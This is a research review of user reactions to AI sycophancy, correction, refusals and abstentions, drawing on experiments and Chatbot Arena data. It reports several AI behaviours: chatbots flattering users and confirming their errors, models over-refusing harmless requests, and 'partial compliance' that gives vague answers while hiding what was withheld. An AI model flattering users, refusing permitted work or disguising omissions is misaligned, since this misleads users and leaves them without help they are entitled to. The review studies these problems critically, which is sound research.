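The baseline in the policy discussions was an ordinary chatbot, and ordinary chatbots validate people a great deal. The baseline chatbot affirmed the user in 78 per cent of replies on a benchmark of social situations and personal opinions, compared with 50 per cent for the objective version and 94 per cent for both sycophantic ones. In the choice experiment, the neutral assistant's validating language was removed in the second pass. Switching from that assistant to a sycophantic one therefore adds all the warmth and approval that people are used to, rather than just adding to what an ordinary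 chatbot already gives them.

Both results follow if people want agreement only up to a point. Suppose the applicant for the warehouse job gets a bare list of edits, then a version that opens by saying her experience suits the role. She will probably prefer the second. If a third version adds that she writes beautifully and any employer would be lucky to have her, she may like it no better, or start to wonder whether the assistant has read the letter.

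Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with 1,500 people. Each participant faced ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or which public policy to support. They said which way they were leaning, and in most cases then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

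People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that counted for some of them, though this difference was only weakly significant. The effects are tiny, but they go against the idea that more flattery always wins more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of sycophancy they like most.

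The comparisons line up as follows:

| Setting | Assistants compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal conflicts | Endorsing and disapproving | Endorsing rated 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
| Personal advice | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one |
| Policy discussions | Baseline and objective | Baseline about 0.64 points higher for satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
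| Policy discussions | Hard-sycophantic and baseline | No detectable difference |
| Economic and social decisions | More sycophantic and baseline | More sycophantic rated 0.07 points lower for usefulness, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The bliss-point explanation fits all five rows, but so do others. People may want more validation when they discuss a quarrel than when they discuss plastic bags, which could account for part of the difference. Making people choose can also turn a slight preference into a clear majority, because even those who barely care must pick. In the policy ratings, baseline satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for flattery to raise it.

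Naveed and Fain's smaller study can't rule out a modest preference for sycophancy either. Based on the adjusted differences they report, the hard-sycophantic version scored about 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 below it on satisfaction, with about 50 people in each group. The decision experiment, with about 10,000 conversations, could detect a small effect much more easily, but it covered few of the intimate subjects on which people might enjoy flattery most. A direct test would let people choose between a neutral, an ordinary and a very sycophantic assistant for both personal and practical questions.

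An ordinary chatbot can also change people's minds even though it is agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann included a condition with no chat, which the conflict experiments lacked. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than those who decided alone. The chatbot encouraged them but also mentioned facts and objections they had overlooked. Making it more sycophantic weakened this convergence. Someone who likes a mildly agreeable assistant may therefore get some of the benefit of a challenging one.

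### The people who chose otherwise

In the choice experiment, 45.4 per cent of participants preferred to continue with an assistant other than the sycophantic one, so an assistant designed to suit the majority would not have been the first choice of nearly half of them. "People prefer sycophancy" is also too simple a summary because the sycophantic assistant was the most popular of three options after a few minutes of conversation about a personal matter.

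A three-way vote doesn't show how the sycophantic assistant would do against either rival alone. Without the challenging assistant, some of its supporters would have chosen the neutral one and others the sycophantic one. Depending on such second choices, the sycophantic assistant's win rate against a single rival could be between about 55 and 80 per cent. The lower figure would mean the public is almost evenly divided, and the higher one would mean a strong general preference for validation.

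The minority also aren't necessarily a fixed type of person who enjoys being challenged. Each participant made only one choice about one situation, and might have chosen differently for another problem or on another day. To find out, researchers would need to offer the same people the choice repeatedly. But the reasons people gave suggest that the split was not random. Those who wanted to feel understood tended to pick a different assistant from those who wanted an objective opinion, and most people want each of these at some time.

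Other qualities can matter more than how much an assistant agrees. In the decision experiment, people rated GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, nearly three times the difference that extra sycophancy made. Users also have little choice of less agreeable models, so people who would rather hear the case against their plan currently have to ask for it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

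## Why correction is unwelcome and when people accept it

An assistant's disagreement can put people off because it embarrasses them, denies them the confirmation they wanted, seems cold, or seems mistaken. Kinder wording could fix the coldness but wouldn't help someone who thinks the assistant has its facts wrong. The evidence so far suggests that people mind both being contradicted and how the assistant words it, but they probably mind less when the subject is practical work than when it is their own conduct.

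### Four explanations

The embarrassment explanation goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1955 used the word "face" for the social value people claim for themselves when they deal with others. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to decide for oneself. Telling the warehouse applicant that her dates are wrong threatens her positive face, because it implies she was careless or dishonest, and telling her to change them threatens her negative face. If people dislike correction because they lose face, they should mind it less when it is polite, private or requested, or when they don't care what the critic thinks of them.

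Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not like an assistant better the more it agreed with them, so people may want confirmation only up to a point. If instead people simply want to hear that they are right, a correction will disappoint them however kindly the assistant words it.

If coldness is the problem, a warm correction should be as welcome as warm agreement.

If people doubt that the AI is right, they will probably accept a correction once they can check it. Without proof, rejecting it can be reasonable. Suppose the applicant is 90 per cent sure of her three years, and the assistant judges such claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. In 100 cases like hers, 10 claims would be wrong and the assistant would object to 8 of them, but it would also object to 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of its 26 objections, about 31 per cent, would be justified. After an objection,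 she should be less sure of her dates but still think they are probably right. An observer could easily mistake her doubt about the correction for an unwillingness to hear bad news.

### Separating tone from content

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study how people react when they have made real mistakes. Participants would write or calculate something, and an assistant would either correct or endorse their errors, in either a warm or a cold tone. If only tone mattered, people would rate a warm correction as highly as a warm endorsement. Adding proof to half of the corrections would show how much of the resistance comes from doubt that the correction is right. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

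Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adopted the user's opinion and argued for it, while two kept presenting pros and cons. Within each pair, one version complimented the user and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed, was lower with the agreeing versions (2.09 against 2.75). Compliments had no detectable effect on it.

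Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, so this result doesn't establish that only content matters. They rated the complimentary versions 4.97 out of 7 on qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral versions 4.81. The study also had no cold version, and it tested lists of pros and cons rather than corrections.

The effect of agreement depended on the assistant's tone. People found a complimentary assistant more authentic when it kept to a balanced view (4.03) than when it changed its view to match theirs (3.55), but they found a neutral assistant more authentic when it changed its view (4.09 against 3.71). Trust followed the same pattern. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man", while another, who had the neutral, agreeing version, concluded that it agreed because "I was making good points". The pattern was only modestly significant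 (p = 0.033), but it suggests that compliments harm an assistant's credibility less when it doesn't also change its view to match the user's.

Cheng and colleagues also had a model rewrite verdicts on imagined disputes in the tone of a close friend, but the friendlier wording did not detectably raise quality ratings. Isley and colleagues, however, found a large benefit when they rewrote human Reddit comments more politely. The benefit was no smaller among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong (1.66 points on the seven-point scale), so it did not depend on sympathy for the poster. It was smaller when the original comment was more considerate, so tone probably matters most when criticism is harsh.

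Isley's participants were onlookers, but *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) covers people who received the criticism themselves. Those who also saw a positive summary written by an AI rated their reviewers as fairer (5.80 against 5.15), but did not find the feedback more useful. The summary apparently made the criticism easier to take but not more convincing. Politeness also has limits. Naveed and Fain instructed their accuracy-first assistant to remain respectful, but people still rated it less respectful than the others.

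A model asked to change its tone may also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues scored how far a model's judgement of a quarrel depended on hearing it from the user's side. A score of 0.5 meant no effect, and higher scores meant the model favoured the user. Asking Claude Sonnet 5 to be more considerate raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model first reached a judgement and then reworded it, the score was 0.48. A researcher who prompts a model for a "warm correction" may therefore be testing a weaker correction.

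LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment that Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral are running at MIT. They distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, where a model moves a factual answer towards what the user believes, from "verbal" sycophancy, the flattery and reassurance around the answer. They vary both kinds in the AI's answers, ask people how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice, and measure how far opinions shift and whether decisions improve. If some participants get one kind without the other, the results could separate the effects of content from those of tone. Raux compares this to advice from a friend, where a kind delivery sometimes helps but softening the message can also backfire. Because the questions have factual answers, the experiment should be closer to real correction than a debate about self-driving cars is. The team has not yet reported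 how people responded.

### Saving face in moral dilemmas

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, built an experiment around Goffman's idea. In Korea, 31 people with experience of AI each discussed three moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend before the wedding that their fiancé had been unfaithful. They used a different style of assistant for each:

- One protected positive face by praising the participant's choice and running down the alternative.
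- One protected negative face by offering no opinion and stressing that the decision was the participant's own.
- One spared neither, and asked about the advantages and disadvantages of both options. Ryu and colleagues call this one "neutral".

Participants changed their choice in only 3.2 per cent of conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence rose by 9.0 points with the praising assistant, 8.4 with the non-committal one and 4.7 with the questioning one. The questioning assistant also left them less dogmatic. They scored 5.18 out of 7 for openness after talking to it, compared with 4.09 after the praising assistant and 4.29 after the non-committal one.

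In interviews, participants said the questions felt confrontational at first, as the face explanation predicts. Many later valued them, and described their final positions as more "sophisticated" or "concrete". But the explanation does not easily account for reactions to the non-committal assistant, which most participants found insincere even though it threatened nobody's face. They seem to have wanted an adviser who would engage with the problem. Their preferences also depended on how sure they were. One participant said that comfort helps when your mind is already made up, while those who were unsure got more from being challenged.

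Ryu and colleagues did not measure embarrassment, so a simple wish for confirmation could also explain their results. Because the dilemmas had no right answer, the questioning assistant challenged people rather than correcting them. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing personal at stake.

### Students who did not notice the flattery

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied real mistakes. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Each program had four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. The students had a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. The chatbots were otherwise meant to be alike, including in tone.

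With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3 per cent of the improvement that fixing every error would have brought. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 4.8 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally, but the sycophantic one led them further into error.

Most of the 24 students didn't notice that the chatbots differed in how readily they agreed. Afterwards, 12 said they had seen no difference, 5 mentioned something unrelated to agreement, such as formatting, and only 7 described one chatbot as more agreeable or less forthcoming with alternatives. Some blamed themselves, including one who attributed a poor result to asking uninformed questions. The students did sense part of the effect, rating their programs as more improved and themselves as more engaged after working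 with the correcting chatbot.

The students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. The study had only 24 students and could have missed a modest difference, but they showed no sign of the clear dislike that people had for a critical assistant in a quarrel. Bo and colleagues' example of a correcting reply opens with "Great idea" before addressing the misconceptions, and the mistakes were in code. So people don't always dislike correction, at least when it is friendly and helps with a task they want to finish.

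One student did resist when the chatbot correctly pointed out that the program was overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The student dismissed this, left the code as it was and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted on the point. Either a desire to be right or honest doubt about the chatbot would explain this behavior.

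### Correction by a machine or a person

People might take criticism from a machine more easily because a machine won't think less of them or tell their colleagues. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) supports this with a qualitative study of 20 software engineers who had their code reviewed by colleagues and by ChatGPT. Engineers reframed negative comments, talked them through, avoided them or became defensive. With ChatGPT, they seemed to feel less emotional strain and have less need to manage their feelings. But interviews can't show whether this was because no colleague was involved or because ChatGPT was more polite.

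Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found something closer to the opposite. They asked 761 full-time workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either a colleague or ChatGPT, and measured self-threat, the feeling that something has called one's competence or standing into question. The averages were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more threat:

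| Helper | Help requested | Help not requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Participants found help they had asked for more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a colleague. When they hadn't asked for help, the source made no detectable difference. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague is less threatening because it feels like part of a normal exchange of favours, whereas asking a machine doesn't.

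These two studies don't necessarily conflict, because each compares ChatGPT with a different kind of person. A friendly colleague who agrees to help is easier to face than one who lists the faults in your code. Harari and Amir also studied offers of help, which may imply a weakness without naming one.

The source of criticism seems to matter less for what people do with it. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), participants moderating social media posts received feedback labelled as from either an AI or a human expert. When the post came from the other political side and the feedback argued against the participant, they accepted it at a rate of 0.777 with the AI label and 0.762 with the human one, not a significant difference. Cheng and colleagues also found, using imagined disputes, that the label affected how people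 rated the advice but not how much it influenced them.

### Experts and people who want criticism

Experts have more reason than novices to doubt a correction, and more standing to lose. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports interviews with scientific reviewers who had received AI comments on their reviews. Most of their complaints were about quality. They called the comments generic, and one said that requests for more detail should come with guidance on how to provide it. Several ignored the feedback. But one suggested that senior reviewers might question why an expert needed the advice at all, an objection that has more to do with status than with quality.

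Repeated disagreement does not seem to make experts less willing to accept AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a group of 55 experts who always received AI advice became less willing to accept it as the study went on, but those the AI had contradicted more often were no less accepting later than the others (p = 0.949). The group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

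Too much criticism can discourage learners, even when they are generally willing to be corrected. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes trainee counsellors who felt overwhelmed when an AI criticised most of their responses. One became upset because it "kept saying the same thing".

Some users look for criticism and have trouble getting it. Two of the students Bo and colleagues interviewed always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas. Another changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to put honesty ahead of validation, but said it still offered validation.

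### When people accept correction

In experiments on help in general, people found it less threatening when they had asked for it. Harari and Amir repeated their experiment with 571 people, who imagined an assistant built into PowerPoint. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when people had asked for help and 2.93 when the assistant offered it unprompted, and people were also more willing to accept help they had requested. Asking permission first was no better than going ahead without asking (2.84). Requested corrections are plausibly easier to accept too, but these participants only imagined receiving help and were not told they had made a mistake.

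People may also accept corrections they can check. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study with 100 participants, those using a model that endorsed their factual errors trusted it only 58 per cent of the time, and their trust fell during the task. People can therefore turn against flattery about facts, which are easier to check than a verdict on a quarrel. But this doesn't show that proof makes a correction welcome. The student who dismissed the warning about overfitting could have tested the suggested fix and chose not to.

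None of these experiments varied the stakes, so it is plausible but untested that people accept correction when a mistake would have serious consequences. An applicant with an interview the next day might be grateful that someone caught the wrong dates, but she might also be more defensive because she has more to lose.

The evidence for addressing the work instead of the person is better, but most of it comes from feedback between people. Harari and Amir cite older research showing that people respond less constructively when feedback draws their attention from the task to themselves. Two AI studies fit this pattern. In the live chats about real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical assistant to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people liked it less. The students' chatbot criticized their code, and the students liked it as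 much as the flattering one. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Encouragement may also help. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), people answered questions from an AI interviewer that commented on each answer. One person who received only suggestions for improvement said these "felt more like an evaluation than a conversation". People rated the version that combined suggestions with encouragement the most useful, though one user thought it still "pointed out too many things".

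Researchers could directly test whether people react differently to criticism of their work than to criticism of themselves by wording the same correction in two ways. One assistant would tell an applicant that her letter lists three years of experience while her CV lists eighteen months. The other would tell her that she had exaggerated her experience.

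## How users react when an AI refuses a request as harmful

Unlike a correction, a refusal usually leaves users with nothing they asked for. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI should not help with weapons, illegal drugs or self-harm, but when people compare responses, they rarely choose a refusal. This is partly because the refusals they see are often responses to much milder requests. Their reaction also depends on what the assistant offers instead, and they dislike a refusal least when the assistant doesn't say it is refusing.

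### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two language models, and vote for the better response or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single prompt. To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a small language model to sort the rest. The model classified 88 per cent of the responses in a test set correctly.

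In an ethical refusal, the model turns down a request as illegal, unsafe or improper, such as a request for help hacking a computer. In a technical refusal, which is closer to abstention, the model cites a lack of information or ability, for example when a user asks for the current gold price. In a disclaimer, the model expresses a reservation but attempts the task anyway. In one of Pasch's examples, a model says that it does not encourage gambling and then gives a betting formula. A response that declined the task but offered a legal alternative still counted as a refusal.

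| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch calls the shortfall a refusal penalty. Ties lower all the win rates. Nearly a third of comparisons involving normal responses end in a tie, so a win rate of 36 per cent means that normal responses win slightly more often than they lose. Excluding ties, normal responses win 52 per cent of the time, technical refusals 26 per cent and ethical refusals 14 per cent. Ethical refusals tie unusually often, probably because both models sometimes refuse and leave the voter little to choose between. The 4 per cent figure excludes those pairs because it covers only comparisons in which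 the other model gave a normal answer.

The penalty was still larger for ethical refusals (37 points) than for technical ones (21 points) after Pasch adjusted for which models wrote the responses, how long they were and how closely they matched the prompt. One possible explanation is that users may feel judged by an ethical refusal, but not by a technical one that only describes what the model can't do. Pasch couldn't test this because the data included votes but not the voters' reasons.

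Refusals lower a model's overall win rate only slightly because they are rare. If a model refuses 5 per cent of prompts on ethical grounds and answers the rest normally, its win rate is 0.95 × 36 + 0.05 × 8 = 34.6 per cent, or 1.4 points lower than if it had answered everything. If its rivals never refuse, its refusals win only 4 per cent of the time and the loss is 1.6 points. But refusals affect some users more than others. A nurse who often asks about overdoses may run into them every day, while someone who asks for recipes may never see one. Users who vote against a model for refusing may also continue to use it.

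### Harmful and harmless requests

Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, an automated filter for harmful content. It left 70 per cent unflagged. Many of these were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. The filter misses some subtle harms, so not all of the 70 per cent were over-refusals, but many probably were.

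Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the filter had flagged the prompt. Refusals won 11 per cent of those comparisons, compared with 7 per cent for unflagged prompts. When the prompt concerned illegal activity, refusals won 15 per cent, lost 34 per cent and tied 51 per cent. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it.

That is plausible, but the result also depends on what the other model did. A plainly illegal request is more likely to make both models refuse, which produces more ties and lets one refusal win against another. Pasch does not separate cases where both models refused from cases where only one did, so the figures don't show that voters preferred a refusal to a full set of illegal instructions. Some voters may also have been testing the models and voted for the one that passed.

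The results for other categories are less reliable. The published figures for sexual prompts and violent prompts are identical in every column, although one category covers 42 prompts and the other 234, so one set may be a copying error. The reported win rate for refusals is only 5 per cent in both categories, which might mean that users found them prudish.

### Refusals by newer models

All the models in Pasch's data predate 2025, and refusal rates have since fallen in some models and risen in others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive versions of several models and found that the updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models on harmless tasks with a persona assigned in the prompt, and found that mistaken refusals fell sharply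 in later Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2.

AI models still often refuse legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a panel of leading models refused 30.2 per cent of biology prompts. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused these harmless prompts more often (57.9 per cent) than borderline ones (51.9 per cent).

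These studies count refusals but don't measure how users feel about them. No one seems to have published an analysis like Pasch's for 2026 models. The calculation above is easy to redo with a current model's refusal rate, but the penalty for each refusal may also have changed, because newer models more often offer an alternative when they refuse.

### Different ways of saying no

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that the style of a refusal matters. Its two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions, compared a brief denial that gave no reasons to factual, opinionated and diverting denials. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

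Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted some of these styles for a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. They compared five kinds of response:

- A direct refusal declines without elaborating.
- An explained refusal declines and gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives general information and leaves out the details that someone could act on.
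- Full compliance answers the question completely.

Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, which produced 3,840 evaluations. The researchers told participants to imagine a harmless motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. For a question about making fire without matches, for example, the harmless motive was preparing for a camping trip and the malicious one was destroying evidence of a crime. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance.

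The table shows how far each kind of refusal differed from full compliance, in points on seven-point scales. Full compliance averaged 5.52 for satisfaction.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Apparent transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.36 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −1.71 |
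| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −0.62 |

Partial compliance cut the damage by more than half on all of these measures. Giving reasons or alternatives also helped, but much less. The votes in Pasch's study fit this pattern. Longer ethical refusals, which more often contain reasons or alternatives, did better, and a refusal one standard deviation longer than average had a win rate 9 points higher. Echoing the user's topic helped less. A similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt came with a gain of only 1.6 points.

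### Harmless and malicious motives

The motive participants imagined made little difference to their ratings, accounting for at most 2.3 per cent of the variation in any of them. Even when playing someone with bad intentions, they liked full compliance best, with satisfaction about 1.25 points higher than for partial compliance, and judged it more ethically appropriate than any of the refusals.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the questions were mild. One was "How do vaccines work?", paired with the malicious motive of writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. An accurate explanation of vaccines would do little for such a speech, so participants had good reason to think the chatbot should answer. Zheng and colleagues also screened every response for harmful content, so their results don't show whether people would approve of an AI that gives real help with a crime.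 The researchers also couldn't check that participants stayed in role.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people resented refusals more when their imagined motive was malicious, but their own figures suggest that people minded refusals somewhat more when the motive was harmless. Their statistical model tries to separate the effects of the motive, the kind of response and whether the response suited the motive. In this experiment the first two completely determine the third, so there is no unique way to divide the effect among them. The average ratings implied by the model don't depend on that division. By those averages, satisfaction with direct refusals was about 0.7 points lower when the motive was harmless than when it was malicious, and satisfaction with explained refusals was about 0.6 points lower. Satisfaction with partial compliance was almost the same in both cases.

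### What partial compliance hides

A serious drawback of partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is that the response gives no sign that anything is missing. It appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, which they describe as an "illusion of compliance".

One of their questions asked how best to recover deleted messages from a phone, and in the harmless version the user was trying to recover a relative's photos and messages. If the assistant replies that recovery depends on the device and on whether there is a backup, the user may take that as an answer and conclude that nothing more can be done. After an open refusal, they would at least have known to ask somewhere else. They also can't tell from the vague reply whether the assistant lacks the knowledge or suspects them of snooping, so they don't know that explaining their situation might help.

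Participants could not discover this problem because they rated each response immediately, without trying to use it. They even rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons, although the chatbot told them it was withholding something only when it refused. Their preference might be quite different after they had tried and failed to recover the messages.

One argument for being vague is that people often use similar tactics with each other to be polite, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Another is that if an assistant lists what it left out, it may offend an innocent user or tell a malicious one what to look for. But it could mostly avoid both problems by saying briefly that it is giving only general information.

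The experiment doesn't show whether partial compliance would be less popular if it came with an admission that it was incomplete, because no response gave the same general information with that admission. Redirection was open about declining, but it offered different information. In Pasch's study, responses with ethical disclaimers won 27 per cent of comparisons with normal responses, while ethical refusals won 4 per cent. This suggests that being open about a reservation need not make a response much less popular. However, many of the responses with disclaimers go on to do the whole task, so users may accept the reservation only because they get what they wanted.

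### Safe completions

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether training is likely to encourage partial compliance. In responses they collected from nine language models, partial compliance was less common than other kinds of refusal. They then used five reward models and GPT-4o to score all five kinds of response. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the refusals. Several of these evaluators ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious, but two reward models ranked full compliance first even for questions that looked harmful. The low scores for partial compliance may be reasonable, since a reward model should usually penalise vague answers.

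OpenAI has tried to reward limited help directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used to train GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral terms about the circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge. It refused outright when the user asked for the same details but began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

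The newer method scores the response instead of the request. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance that is hard to misuse, and declining with a reason and alternatives. During training, each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two, so the model learns to give as much help as it safely can. For example, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer with useful general advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

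Unlike Zheng's partial compliance, the response in Yuan and colleagues' example states its limits. Asked the neutral version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 replies that it can't help with detailed instructions, refers the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft a list of questions for suppliers. The helpfulness score also rewards transparent, well-reasoned refusals. But the description of general guidance doesn't require the model to tell users that it has left something out, so some safe completions could still mislead them as partial compliance does. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this by keeping the refusal explicit while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

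More recently, Yuan and colleagues had human reviewers compare pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, taken from real ChatGPT use. In one test, the two models differed only in their safety training. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. In another, they found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 32 per cent, but GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways. Reviewers also favoured safe completions when asked to weigh helpfulness against the risk of harm.

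The human raters did not think the extra help made the responses more dangerous. In the controlled test, they rated 90 per cent of safe completions as safe, compared with 87 per cent of responses from the refusal-trained model. OpenAI's automated grading showed a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests for illicit help, although the failures tended to be less severe.

These reviewers were recruited to judge other people's requests, so they may be more patient with a limited answer than someone who needed a full one. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Still, the comparison shows that refusal-trained models leave out help that reviewers consider both useful and safe.

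### How current models word their refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the 3,200 outcomes by what the model did, what reason it gave and how it phrased the reply. The models complied fully in 17 per cent of cases and partly in 4 per cent. In 77 per cent they replied without doing what the user had asked, and a safety filter blocked any reply to most of the few remaining requests.

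Of these 77 per cent, 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal. Another 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's rules and 1 per cent a lack of ability. Citing the rules makes the developer seem responsible for the refusal, while an ethical reason makes the user seem at fault. In Goffman's terms, an ethical reason is a greater threat to the user's face, or self-image. It may still be better than no reason, given how badly direct refusals did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but that experiment didn't compare kinds of reason.

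OpenAI and Anthropic models have almost stopped apologising when they refuse requests. Those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for those from early 2026. Users may not miss the apologies much. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots' refusals tended to moralise despite their contrite openings, which makes the apologies seem inconsiderate. Practical help has partly replaced apologies. The models supplied a safer alternative in 39 per cent of refusals, and in 55 per cent they offered one or suggested another topic.

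A judgemental tone is most worrying when the user is in distress. Models replied more sympathetically to prompts about suicide and self-harm than to other prompts, but about 40 per cent of their refusals of these prompts still described the request as wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that this could deepen a person's shame, and contrast it with clinical guidance that calls for a non-judgemental attitude. But they analysed only the models' text and did not ask users how it made them feel.

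*PsychoSafe* (2026) tries to improve such replies by training a model to refuse using psychological research on supportive communication. Its evaluation has a similar gap, because language models graded the 500 test replies and two people checked the grading. In a conversation about mental health, the wording of a single reply may matter less than what follows it. Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Single Turn* that users experience a refusal as part of a developing interaction. Pasch and Zheng, however, both studied single replies, with no chance for the user to explain or for the assistant to reconsider.

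## How users react when an AI says it does not know

When an AI says it does not know, the user is left without an answer, as with a refusal, but the AI is describing its own limits and does not judge the user. The closest equivalent in Chatbot Arena is a technical refusal. Voters rated technical refusals less harshly than ethical ones, but still clearly preferred normal answers.

Many people say their ideal AI would admit when it doesn't know something, but they are much less pleased when an AI does so in reply to a particular question.

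### Wrong answers compared with no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues compared how people reacted to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions within a single session in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In February 2026, 599 adults in the United States each read an AI's replies to 18 questions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers or what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance. The researchers had deliberately made many of the replies false and told participants this only afterwards.

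Each group saw 18 replies. One group saw 9 correct and 9 wrong answers. Two groups saw 2 abstentions and two saw 4, with the other replies split evenly between correct and wrong answers. The abstentions read "I'm unable to answer that question". In one group of each pair, the AI also gave a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

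| Group | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 abstentions, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 abstentions, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

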